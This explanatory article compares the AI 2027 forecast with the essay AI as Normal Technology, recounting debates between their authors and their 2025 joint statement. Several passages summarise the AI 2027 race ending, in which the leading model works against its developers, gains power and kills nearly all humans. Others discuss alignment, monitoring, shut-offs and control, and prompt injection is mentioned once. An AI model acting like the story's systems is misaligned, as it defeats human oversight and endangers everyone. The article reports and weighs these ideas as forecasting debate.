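# Shared predictions by rival camps on how fast AI will transform the world

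## The two camps and what each forecast in April 2025

In November 2025, two camps with opposed forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world published a joint list of points on which they agree.

Both forecasts appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and by 2030 have either killed nearly everyone or left the United States in effective control of the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote their drafts to make them readable. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects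 to take decades.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor also signed, defines *strong AGI* (from "artificial general intelligence") as AI systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a research supplement to *AI 2027*, uses *superintelligence* for a more capable system, one vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. "Vastly" here means, roughly, that the AI's lead over the best professional is twice the best professional's lead over the median one. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence", as people usually use it, is incoherent. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid series of capability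 gains caused by AI systems improving AI systems.

### The chain of steps in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds its models mainly to speed up AI research. Better models do more of the research, which produces better models sooner.

AI 2027 measures this loop with an "AI R&D progress multiplier." AI improves partly because companies spend more computing power on it and partly because researchers find better algorithms, which get more capability from the same computing power. The multiplier covers only the algorithms. If OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it, the multiplier is 1.5. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027.

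In March 2027 OpenBrain develops an automated coder, which AI 2027 calls a "superhuman coder". It can do any coding that the company's best engineer can do, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in bulk. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that coding would then go about a hundred times faster, but overall algorithmic progress only about five times faster (four in the story), because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide which ones are worth running. In August an automated AI researcher takes over those decisions too, and algorithmic progress reaches 25 times its normal speed.

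A multiplier of 25 means a year of algorithmic progress every two weeks. Computing power keeps growing at its ordinary pace, and AI 2027 counts algorithms and computing power as about equal sources of progress in normal times, so total progress would run at roughly (25 + 1) / 2 = 13 times its usual speed. By November OpenBrain has an AI researcher far beyond any human one, and by December it has superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland assign those two milestones multipliers of 250 and 2,000.

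Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the dates by guessing how long each step would take human researchers with no AI help and no extra computing power, then shortening that time by the multiplier, which rises along the way. For the step from the automated AI researcher to the one far beyond any human, their middle guess is 19 years for humans working alone. That becomes about nine months at 25 times the speed and about four weeks at 250 times. With the multiplier climbing from 25 to 250 during the step, they get roughly four months.

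The forecast's inputs are uncertain. The 19-year figure is the middle of a range from 2.3 to 380 years, and the figure of 25 is based mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. If an automated coder arrives in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. That range of three months to more than seventy years rules out very little, and its middle value, April 2028, is four months later than the date in the story.

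In the scenario, the wider economy changes after AI research does. OpenBrain releases its superintelligence to the public in mid-2028. The United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where officials waive regulations and AI systems direct human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the new factories produce a million robots a month, and most of that output is used to expand production further. Lifland, interviewed in August 2026 on episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, called this an industrial explosion that follows the intelligence explosion.

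The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when researchers find signs that the leading model is working against them and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The AI systems gain power mostly by being useful, until in mid-2030 they kill nearly all humans with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing, and OpenBrain spends a few months rebuilding a model whose reasoning people can read. The economic boom of 2028 arrives almost on schedule in both endings. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but had trouble producing one that seemed realistic.

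### Most likely year and median

*AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, though many readers took the title to mean that it would arrive that year. A forecaster's *median timeline* is the year by which the forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. The median is later than the most likely year when the distribution is right-skewed, with a long tail of late dates. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, since an invention cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive almost arbitrarily late.

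Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the arrival of some milestone (the numbers are invented):

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in that year | 5% | 15% | 13% | 11% | 9% | 47% |
| Chance of arrival by the end of it | 5% | 20% | 33% | 44% | 53% | – |

The most likely single year is 2027, but 80% of the probability falls after it. The cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2030, which makes 2030 the median. The same forecaster could honestly give a journalist either year.

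In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a one in five chance of things moving at least that quickly. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the scenario's date at 2027 because that was still his most likely year and, Alexander admitted, because changing it would be annoying.

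Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, another of the supplements, gave figures for the automated coder alone. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's 2030, while three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch came out at 2033. The tails are long: Jurkovic's 80% range ended in 2040, and the other two ran past 2050. For strong AGI, according to the joint statement, the medians in April 2025 were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. (All three have moved since.)

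Several newspapers later reported that the team had been confident of 2027 and was now backing away. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had never been confident of any year, and that reporters were comparing an old most-likely year with a new median. The complaint is fair, though the team conceded that it had not displayed its medians very prominently. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already added a note about the difference between the two measures to the scenario's opening page in November 2025.

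### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay about two weeks after *AI 2027*. They did not write it as a reply, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) attribute the timing to coincidence. "Normal" is a slightly unfortunate word for what they mean, as they have partly admitted, because they count even electricity as normal. They expect AI to change work profoundly, at the pace people and organisations can absorb it.

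They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Product innovation turns the method into something a hospital or a law firm could use. Users then adopt the product, which takes time because they have to learn what it is good for and change their habits. Finally, institutions adapt as firms reorganise and laws and professional rules change. *Diffusion* is the spread of an invention into products, workplaces and institutions.

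Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from simply switching to electric power. The gains came once they had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. They could learn how to do this only by trying. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

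A *speed limit*, as they use the term, is a cap that the outside world puts on progress because AI has to learn from slow and costly real use. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human in a few hours. Driverless cars also improve through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers cannot let cars crash repeatedly to gather data. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one. Some errors show up only in use. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that isn't available when a prediction would help.

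Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system. They could therefore accept the 25-fold speed-up inside OpenBrain that *AI 2027* forecasts and still reject its forecast for the economy of 2028.

It is harder to say how well the history supports Narayanan and Kapoor. That history is good evidence about technologies that spread only once people had reorganised around them. A dynamo could not redesign a factory, but the AI in Kokotajlo's story does, telling each worker where to put the next part. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. In *AI 2027*, military rivalry persuades governments to remove the barriers, so the essay offers the least response to the part of the scenario that most needs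 one.

Their other main argument is that risk depends on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than on capability, which is what a system can do. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because of tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they reject the idea that capable systems will therefore become powerful. People can withhold power by limiting a system's access, monitoring it, building in automatic shut-offs and keeping its actions reversible. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this kind of control. They also doubt that AI will get far beyond people who use AI themselves, and they predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against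 their own interests.

The two texts agree that AI systems would gain power mainly by being given it, not by seizing it. For most of the race ending in AI 2027, officials hand the systems control of security, then research strategy, then weapons, each time for reasons that look sensible. The camps differ over whether institutions under pressure would hold back.

### What each text implies for 2027, 2030 and 2040

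| | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, the story | Automated coder in March, superintelligence in December | Nearly all humans dead by mid-year (race ending), or a world government under US control (slowdown ending) | No figure; the race ending stops at 2035, with humanity gone |
| *AI 2027* authors' medians for strong AGI, April 2025 | Not yet reached | Reached for Kokotajlo (2028), not for Lifland or Larsen (2031) | Reached for all three |
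| *AI as Normal Technology* | No figure in the essay; "pretty much like the world in 2025", its authors said that September | No figure; gradual change | No figure; effects on a timescale of decades |

Some of the apparent gap between the texts arises because the rows compare different kinds of forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor set out to describe the median outcome, while *AI 2027* tells a story that its own authors consider a fast case. But a large gap remains, since a median of 2031 for strong AGI is still far from decades of gradual change.

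The last row has blanks because Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe 2035 or 2045, though the *AI 2027* authors have pressed them to. They think human choices could still produce radically different futures, and that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other camp's assumptions. This position is coherent but hard to test, because nobody can score a forecast for 2040 that contains no figure.

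A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the main issue in a dispute. For Alexander, one crux is whether AI can drive its own improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is not a crux for them, because a system cannot remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong" if AI achieves such self-improvement, which makes the question a crux for them too, though a weaker one.

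## Debates in which the camps gave diverging forecasts, 2024 and 2025

Kokotajlo and Narayanan first argued about AI timelines in public five months before *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* came out. By June 2025, authors from the two camps had taken part in at least four exchanges, three of them spoken debates and one a magazine conversation.

### Entanglements, November 2024

On 11 November 2024 the science magazine Undark released an episode of *Entanglements*, a podcast for experts who disagree but are willing to look for common ground. In the episode, *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, Borel and Rothschild played separate interviews with Kokotajlo and Narayanan, then a conversation between the two. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 20% and the chance of some AI catastrophe at about 70%. Narayanan answered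 no to the title's question.

For the programme, Kokotajlo and Narayanan both accepted a definition of AGI as an AI that can do all economically valuable tasks on its own. Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Narayanan gave it at most a 1% chance of arriving by 2029 or 2030, and added that Kokotajlo could more easily persuade him that the chance was one in a million than that it was 50%.

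Kokotajlo and Narayanan interpreted the definition of AGI differently. Kokotajlo described AGI as matching the best humans at anything a person can do by thinking, talking or using a computer, and said it might still be unable to dance. Narayanan took it to mean that nobody, including plumbers and nurses, would technically need to work. This difference may explain some of the gap between the 50% and 1% forecasts, though surely not most of it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute the next April, Narayanan and Kapoor added that the list of economically valuable tasks changes over time. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people turn to work that machines can't yet do. On that view, AGI defined by those tasks could stay out of reach however good AI became.

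An uneventful 2027 would barely separate the two forecasts. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 50% chance that 2027 ends without AGI, and Narayanan's gives at least 99%. An observer who thinks the two men equally likely to be right should therefore move only to about two to one in Narayanan's favour if 2027 ends without AGI, but to at least fifty to one in Kokotajlo's favour if AGI arrives by then. Kokotajlo offered a harsher test of his own view, saying that if 2030 comes and none of this has happened, "then I'm wrong."

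His expected path to AGI broadly matched the scenario in *AI 2027*. He predicted that AI research would go at least ten times faster once AI systems had "research taste", the ability to choose informative experiments. He expected the step from an automated research engineer to superintelligence to take less than a year.

Narayanan agreed with part of this despite his 1% estimate. He thought there was a nontrivial chance that AI would automate AI research within five or ten years, because he considers it some of the easiest professional work to automate, far less complex than being a doctor. He disagreed with Kokotajlo about whether an AI that could do AI research would lead to one with the skills of thousands of other professions. Kokotajlo replied that automated researchers would invent new methods, including ones that let AI learn on the job as quickly as people do. Narayanan said he couldn't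 rule that out but found it unlikely.

Kokotajlo then asked whether "possible" meant a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten chance. Narayanan said perhaps 1% for something like that story, but that it was only one of many things that would all have to happen, each "independently unlikely".

The chance of reaching AGI depends heavily on whether the developments it requires are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it requires three developments, each with a one in ten chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. But if the first is automated AI research, and it makes the other two 90% likely because AI systems are working on them around the clock, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%. That is about eighty times higher, even though the first step is no more likely than before. The two men disagreed about how much the first step helps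 with the rest, and neither put a number on it.

Narayanan also based his low figure on history. People have predicted imminent human-like AI for seventy years, he said, and in the late 1950s the New York Times reported that early neural networks would soon walk, talk and be conscious. He described progress as a stack of S-curves, in which each method improves steeply and then levels off before another takes over, so people on the steep part always believe they are living at a special moment. He also doubted that the language models of 2024 could adapt. He said they play decent chess because their training text contains billions of recorded games, but could not cope if someone changed how the rook moves, whereas a human player could. A long run of failed forecasts is a good reason to start from a low number, but it doesn't help anyone decide how far to raise that number as the systems improve.

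The gap was smaller on policy. Kokotajlo said loss of control was not much of a worry before AGI, when the priority should be to spread power widely, but that *alignment* would matter a great deal afterwards. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Narayanan disagreed, saying that if people ever rely on alignment to stay safe, "then we've already lost." He argued that human minds are black boxes too, and that people protect themselves from each other with outside measures such as door locks. He added that nobody can align the models an adversary is running.

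Kokotajlo then partly conceded. He said that two years at OpenAI had perhaps "gaslit" him, and that he should insist on a higher standard of safety than hoping that training had produced the right goals.

Narayanan had guessed that they would find it easier to agree on policy than on facts. Kokotajlo called this a bold claim, given how differently they saw the scale of the technology's impact, and tested it by proposing laws that would require AI companies to tell the public and the government what their systems can do. Narayanan strongly supported the idea. Kokotajlo wanted people to notice in time that AGI was approaching, while Narayanan thought transparency would help against harms he already worried about. Both said at the end that they had agreed more than they expected.

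### Lifland and Kapoor, May 2025

A month after *AI 2027* appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy nonprofit, hosted an online debate between an author from each camp, Lifland and Kapoor. In *AI as Transformative or Normal Technology*, MacKenzie announced the debate for 6 May 2025, with McKenna Fitzgerald of the nonprofit's staff as moderator. The question was whether a turning point in superhuman AI is imminent, or whether treating AI as if it were human distorts public understanding and policy.

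The detailed account of the debate, by the Substack writer dkalish in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, gives no probabilities from either speaker. Lifland conceded that Kapoor's picture was plausible but thought it much more likely that recent progress would continue and that an AI remote worker far faster than a person would be available soon. Kapoor based his case on the "jagged frontier", the observation that AI is excellent at some kinds of work and very limited at others that look no harder. Both expected AGI to come gradually. They also agreed that policymakers should make companies more open about what their models can do and build up the government's capacity to handle shocks such as sudden job losses.

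Kapoor and Lifland argued hardest about work. Kapoor expected AI to redefine many jobs, with people moving into monitoring AI systems and verifying their output. Lifland thought people would do this only briefly, until AI systems became better at it. Both forecasts include office staff checking AI output in 2026 or 2027, so seeing this would not show who was right. The forecasts differ on whether people would still be doing this work later.

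A blogger who leans to the normal technology side complained in *On different worldviews* that debates between the two camps left too little time to properly discuss the points their disagreement depends on. The blogger thinks the camps differ less in their concrete predictions than in their starting points. Kokotajlo's side starts from AI and asks what it will do to the world, while Narayanan's starts from the world and asks where AI fits in.

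### Limitless, June 2025

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had more time when they met again. Hoffman and Adams, hosts of the technology podcast *Limitless*, gave them over an hour and let them question each other. (In Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), a copy of the episode dated 4 June, the transcript has most of Kokotajlo's lines under Narayanan's name and the reverse. The Limitless transcript is the better one for checking a quotation.)

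Kokotajlo began by asking Narayanan what story he would write in place of *AI 2027* and where the two would diverge. Narayanan said that the world of 2027 would look more or less like the world of 2025 and that the divergence would take decades. He would not pick a single scenario, because people's choices leave a very broad range of futures open, but he did describe the software industry. If AI can write large business programs with little human help, he said, it becomes silly to sell the same program to hundreds of companies. Firms would write software for one company, one team or even one person, and software engineers would mostly talk to clients.

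Kokotajlo answered that he, too, expected 2027 to look much like 2025. In his scenario, AI capabilities rise inside the AI companies during 2027, and new factories start going up in 2028. Because the two forecasters agreed about what most people would see over the following two years, daily life in 2027 cannot settle their dispute. The relevant evidence is inside the AI companies, which may be why both of them care about transparency.

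Asked whether superintelligence would arrive within a decade, Narayanan disputed the premise. He said computers can be dramatically better than humans at chess because computation limits human performance there. Most tasks, he argued, are more like writing, where AI would be only slightly better than the best humans. In his view, more computation would not settle disagreements about what good writing is, add to what is known about the world, or raise the limit on how persuasive a text can be.

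Kokotajlo replied with a less demanding definition of superintelligence, as an AI agent that is at least slightly better than the best humans at every relevant cognitive task. His and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* had required it to be "vastly" better. Under the new definition, if writing has a ceiling just above the best human writers, an AI that reaches the ceiling still qualifies. Narayanan then asked why AI that is a little better than humans would make the economy grow tenfold, when nobody would expect that if humans themselves became a little better at something.

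In his first answer, Kokotajlo explained one method behind the estimate that an automated AI researcher would speed up research by a factor of 25, which he attributed to "hasty back-of-the-envelope" work. Running AI researchers at thirty times human speed is like having a company that works thirty times faster with a thirtieth of the computing power, because the computers have not sped up too. The team therefore asked human AI researchers how much a cut in computing power would slow them down. If the answer were a factor of three, the net speed-up would be 30 / 3 = 10. The team combined several such methods and adjusted the result downwards. He said they had done this only for AI research, not for rocketry or plumbing.

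For the rest of the economy, Kokotajlo argued from the gap between good people and the best. In many fields the best people finish a job in perhaps a quarter of the time a typical professional needs. With a long tail like that, it would be a strange coincidence if the fastest person on record were right at the physical limit. He reckoned that SpaceX gets things done about five times as fast as Boeing, and that superintelligent managers might beat the best human ones by another factor of three to five. He then took the time the United States needed to convert its car factories to aircraft production in the Second World War, divided it by that factor, and arrived at roughly one year for the transformation of 2028.

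Narayanan objected that speeding up one step of a process moves the bottleneck to another. People expected the internet to make knowledge work ten times as productive because nobody would have to visit a library to look up a fact, but looking up facts turned out to be a small part of the work. Similarly, a surgeon who operates twice as fast doesn't double a hospital's output. The overall gain depends more on how much of the work AI leaves untouched than on how fast it does the rest. If AI makes a fifth of a job 25 times faster, the job takes 0.8 + 0.2/25 = 0.81 of its old time, a gain of about 24%. If AI speeds up 95% of the job by the same factor, the time falls to 0.05 + 0.95/25 = 0.09, and the job goes about eleven times faster.

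Kokotajlo's SpaceX comparison is a better reply to this than it first seems. SpaceX had to design, test, buy equipment and debug its assembly lines like everyone else, so its factor-of-five gain already accounts for those bottlenecks. But the comparison rests on one company in one industry, and that company could rely on ordinary suppliers across the economy. Nobody would have that support if everyone tried to speed up at once. Kokotajlo said there was a lot of uncertainty in these numbers.

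His last answer was about quantity. He asked people to imagine that a million aliens land, each slightly better than the best human at everything, and that their population doubles every six months. He said they would outnumber humans in a few years (about six and a half at that rate). Narayanan said that all of this, including the doubling, was a choice that people would not make. He also objected to treating AI systems as a single side, and said developers should build them so that the best defence against a malfunctioning AI is another AI.

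For most of the remaining time, Kokotajlo and Narayanan argued about politics rather than technology. Kokotajlo agreed that capability and power are separable in principle, but he thought that in practice a company with superintelligence would tell the government that China was about to deploy its own, and the government would give way. Narayanan answered that AI companies are less powerful than they look, that the American public is more apprehensive than excited about AI, and that decisions about using it belong to hospitals, banks, law firms and schools. He cited a Canadian court's ruling that Air Canada was liable for the money a passenger lost because its customer service chatbot gave wrong information. He predicted that companies facing that kind of liability will have to find ways to control AI before they deploy it for anything serious.

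Kokotajlo granted that this was roughly how things stood in 2025. He imagined Professor Narayanan in 2028 writing op-eds against letting superintelligences run factories, and the president shouting him down. Kokotajlo said that by March 2028 in his scenario he would give up and spend time with his family, so the time to act was before then. Narayanan said he too would quit if national policy came to revolve around the race to AGI, even before superintelligence existed.

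Kokotajlo expects democratic resistance to fail under the pressure of a race with China, while Narayanan expects it to hold if people prepare for it. These are forecasts about governments, and neither man's expertise in AI gives him much advantage in making them.

Beyond this, they agreed on a surprising amount. Kokotajlo said that a civilisation relying on the alignment of an army of superintelligences had "already messed up", a position Narayanan had taken seven months earlier. Both thought that another fifteen years before superintelligence would make a good outcome much more likely. Narayanan accepted that if capabilities raced ahead and research on controlling AI did not, "we're in a bad place." When he suggested that *AI 2027* might bring about the arms race it warned against, Kokotajlo called that his biggest concern about the work, and said that if he came to regret the work on his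 deathbed, this would probably be why. He had gambled that warning people would do more good than harm.

Near the end, Adams asked both guests to describe the world in 2030. Narayanan expected a few jobs to change radically, perhaps with massive displacement, and most to change task by task. He did not foresee large-scale job replacement by then. He expected quicker disruptions outside the economy, as people form relationships with AI companions and colleges and artists work out their purpose.

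Kokotajlo expected the world to be "utterly radically transformed by 2030, probably". By then, he thought, there would probably be special economic zones full of new mines, factories and chip plants, and these zones could keep growing even if every human in them were sidelined. If he was wrong, he said, the current wave might fade after producing many useful applications, without AI ever automating AI research, and he would perhaps agree with Narayanan.

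### Cotra and Narayanan in Asterisk, April 2025

Neither podcast produced a list of things to watch for, but Narayanan had worked on one that April, before the *Limitless* episode. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, he and Ajeya Cotra looked for observations that would tell their views apart. Cotra was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She did not write *AI 2027*, but she shares the main worry of those who did, that AI companies will apply AI almost entirely to AI research and the rest of the world will feel the results late and suddenly.

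Cotra and Narayanan discussed the speed limit, Narayanan's claim that AI must learn from slow and costly real-world use. Cotra asked what would happen if an AI could learn most of what it needs where data is easy to collect, such as in games, code and simulations, and then apply those skills where data is hard to collect, which researchers call *transfer*. Narayanan said this was the right thing to watch, and then accepted a series of observations as evidence against his own thesis.

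| Observation | Narayanan's response |
|---|---|
| Skills from games or simulations carry over to open-ended real tasks | "Very much a point against the speed limit thesis" |
| A small team builds an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, though too slow and costly to sell | "Super convincing" |
| Staff at AI companies defer to AI across broad areas: it works at team-lead level, handles procurement and moves significant money | Really strong evidence, which would substantially change his views |
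| A general personal assistant works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 | "Definitely be a big shift" |
| A lab develops a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint by talking to the client, with little or no real-world practice | The most convincing set of experiments |
| A model becomes fluent in an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook alone | "Pretty strong evidence" of learning from little data |

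The slow and costly agent matters because it helps show whether useful agents were scarce in 2025 because reliability was too expensive or because it required new ideas. If reliability is only a matter of money, a team willing to pay for the agent to check everything three times should already be able to get it, and cheaper computing will soon bring it to everyone else. Narayanan doubted that money alone would be enough, because he had seen no evidence that more computing power could make agents reliable without new ideas. But if someone had built a reliable agent that was expensive to run, he would not have used its price to defend his view, since he doesn't think cost barriers last long.

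Deference inside AI companies is the only item on the list that would show Cotra's scenario under way before the public felt its effects. She acknowledged that outsiders would probably never get such a clear view. Narayanan supported giving them one, and pointed out that such openness would itself make the change less sudden.

The personal assistant is the easiest item for an ordinary person to judge. Late in the conversation, Cotra described a fairly general assistant that could send emails and book flights, and that worked well enough for Narayanan to want it. He said that he and many others would presumably use one. When GPT-4 came out, he recalled, everyone expected these agents within a week. Developers then ran into problems with context, cost, the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the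 agent reads. If developers overcame all those half-dozen barriers within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how, and it would "significantly change my evaluation."

It is the speed that would surprise him. An assistant that arrived in 2035 would fit his view perfectly well.

Cotra suspected that agents were unreliable because models, though already superhuman at some tasks, were below human level at one or two general skills, above all noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If so, agents would become reliable more or less at once when those skills reached human level, without years of work on rare cases in every trade. She suggested that ten million practice runs on video games might let a model learn to be a lawyer from 10,000 real examples instead of ten million. Narayanan thought slow, trade-by-trade progress was more likely but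 said it was not logically necessary.

They also revealed a few agreements that a reader of the two April texts would not expect. Cotra described companies whose human chief executives must leave the strategy to AI because every competitor does. "I think we're definitely headed for that world," Narayanan said, though he was not sure it was a safety risk and expected it to take decades. His position on warning signs was easier to challenge. Cotra asked how he could be confident that dangers would appear in small forms first. He thought they would by default, and that good measurement would help. Without that assumption, he said, the argument for costly precautions would have the same structure as an argument for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow.

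Cotra raised the hypothetical case of a trial finding that AI could talk high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan preferred tighter controls on the materials, but he accepted that some version of a pause could be justified if the evidence were compelling and no equally good model were freely available, since otherwise a pause would stop nobody.

The list's weakness is that nearly everything on it would move Narayanan towards Cotra, and neither of them drew up a matching list of what would move her towards him. If a year passes and nobody makes any of these observations, that is only weak evidence for the speed limit, for the same reason that a quiet 2027 would be. The list still gives anyone looking back on 2025 and 2026 something definite to check.

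### Worldviews or yes-or-no questions

Narayanan told Cotra that forecasters' focus on questions with clear yes-or-no answers makes those questions very narrow. He would rather test whole worldviews. Each side would state its perspective, the two would gather indicators together, and people would then judge which view fits the data better. He said the speed limit is too imprecise to become a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, but is still testable.

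In their essay, he and Kapoor had used the example of a Metaculus question on when AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity". Forecasters put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95%, but the question defined it by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI could answer all of those without showing that it can replace a single professional, so the forecast does little to settle the dispute.

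The example is good, and the two men's agreement on Limitless about 2027 supports it. Someone could have scored both on a hundred narrow questions about the economy of 2027 and found no difference between them. But Narayanan's alternative, a basket of indicators, needs a judge. Two people who read the present differently will also weigh the indicators differently, and each will find that they confirm their own view. Yes-or-no questions avoid this by fixing in advance what counts. Cotra's list is a compromise, with items concrete enough to recognise. Narayanan said beforehand how much each would change his view, but "well enough that you'd want to use it" still leaves plenty of room for personal judgment.

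### What the debates can show

All four exchanges clarified cruxes and definitions that the written forecasts had left vague. It is unclear whether the arguments changed anyone's forecast, because nobody recorded the speakers' probabilities on an identically worded question before and after. Kokotajlo's date moved from 2027 to around 2028 between the two podcasts, but he said he made that change around the end of 2024, while writing *AI 2027*, and did not credit Narayanan with it. Narayanan gave no new number in 2025 to compare with his earlier 1%.

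Kokotajlo's view on alignment is the most likely case of a changed mind. He softened it during the first conversation and took the softer position again seven months later. That view was about policy, where both men had less to give up.

Rothschild finished the *Entanglements* episode slightly more frightened than she began it, and Borel a little less, but neither gave a number. One reader of the Asterisk conversation reports in *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* that they saw no obvious disagreement when skimming it and noticed the differences only on a close reading. This reader came to think that the biggest crux was whether there is much room above human ability in most real-world tasks, which the two had hardly discussed. Kokotajlo and Narayanan spent a good part of their hour on that question, so a debate can bring out a crux that a friendlier conversation misses.

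Adams closed the *Limitless* episode by asking how informed and earnest people could disagree so widely. Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher, was not surprised, because every claim has philosophers on both sides and high stakes don't change that. Narayanan attributed the disagreement to several causes that reinforce one another.

The camps disagree even about whether AI is spreading quickly now, which data could in principle settle. An August 2024 survey found that generative AI had spread faster than personal computers, which took three years to reach 20% of adults. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite the survey, object that the comparison ignores hours of use and how much more a computer cost than a chatbot, and that on some measures AI may be spreading more slowly than the PC did.

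People also reason with different tools, he said, and disagree about how much weight a historical analogy deserves or what probability estimates are good for. They have different values, and they sort themselves into communities that share all of these things. Observers have called the two outlooks West Coast and East Coast, and Narayanan said he left Silicon Valley after three and a half years partly to get intellectual distance from it.

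Cotra later gave a simpler explanation. In an interview recorded in October 2025, she told Wiblin that people's views on AI risk correlate closely with how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology, and that experts' estimates of this speedup differ by a factor of a thousand. Her explanation is compatible with Narayanan's, since the causes he gave help explain why those estimates differ so much.

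Of the causes he gave, Narayanan thought people could reduce only the disagreement about the present by examining the data and talking to each other. Lifland and colleagues later wrote that the earlier exchanges had "partially hashed out" their differences, and in July 2025 members of both camps met at a workshop to identify those that remained.

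## The joint statement of November 2025

The July workshop was a closed-door meeting on a narrower subject, the use of AI to do AI research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, invited researchers, policy experts and forecasters from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Larsen attended from the *AI 2027* side and Kapoor from the normal technology side. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who had worked on neither text, also attended. Over two days they looked for near-term questions on which the camps strongly disagreed. They were "all quite surprised when the effort failed," according to Lifland and colleagues.

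Carlini then wrote the first draft of a joint statement, drawing on conversations with members of both camps at the workshop, at a conference called the Curve and elsewhere. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it a few times until all five agreed that it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it under their names on 12 November 2025. Carlini did not sign it, and neither did Alexander or Dean, who had written *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen.

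People who look for common ground can always find some, so a failed search for differences is better evidence of agreement. But the three were searching for *strongly held* differences, and much of the disagreement between the camps isn't strongly held. Suppose Kokotajlo gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and Narayanan gives it 1%. (The 40% is invented, but it fits the median of 2030 that Kokotajlo reports in the joint statement.) That is a huge disagreement, but a search for confident, opposed predictions would miss it because both men would bet against strong AGI by then.

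### What the workshop found

CSET's own account of the day-and-a-half meeting, *When AI Builds AI*, gives a less harmonious picture. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), including Larsen, thank Kapoor and Carlini for their part in the discussion. They write that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress towards highly automated AI research and very advanced systems, while the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. The groups easily talked past each other because they had different models of how automation proceeds.

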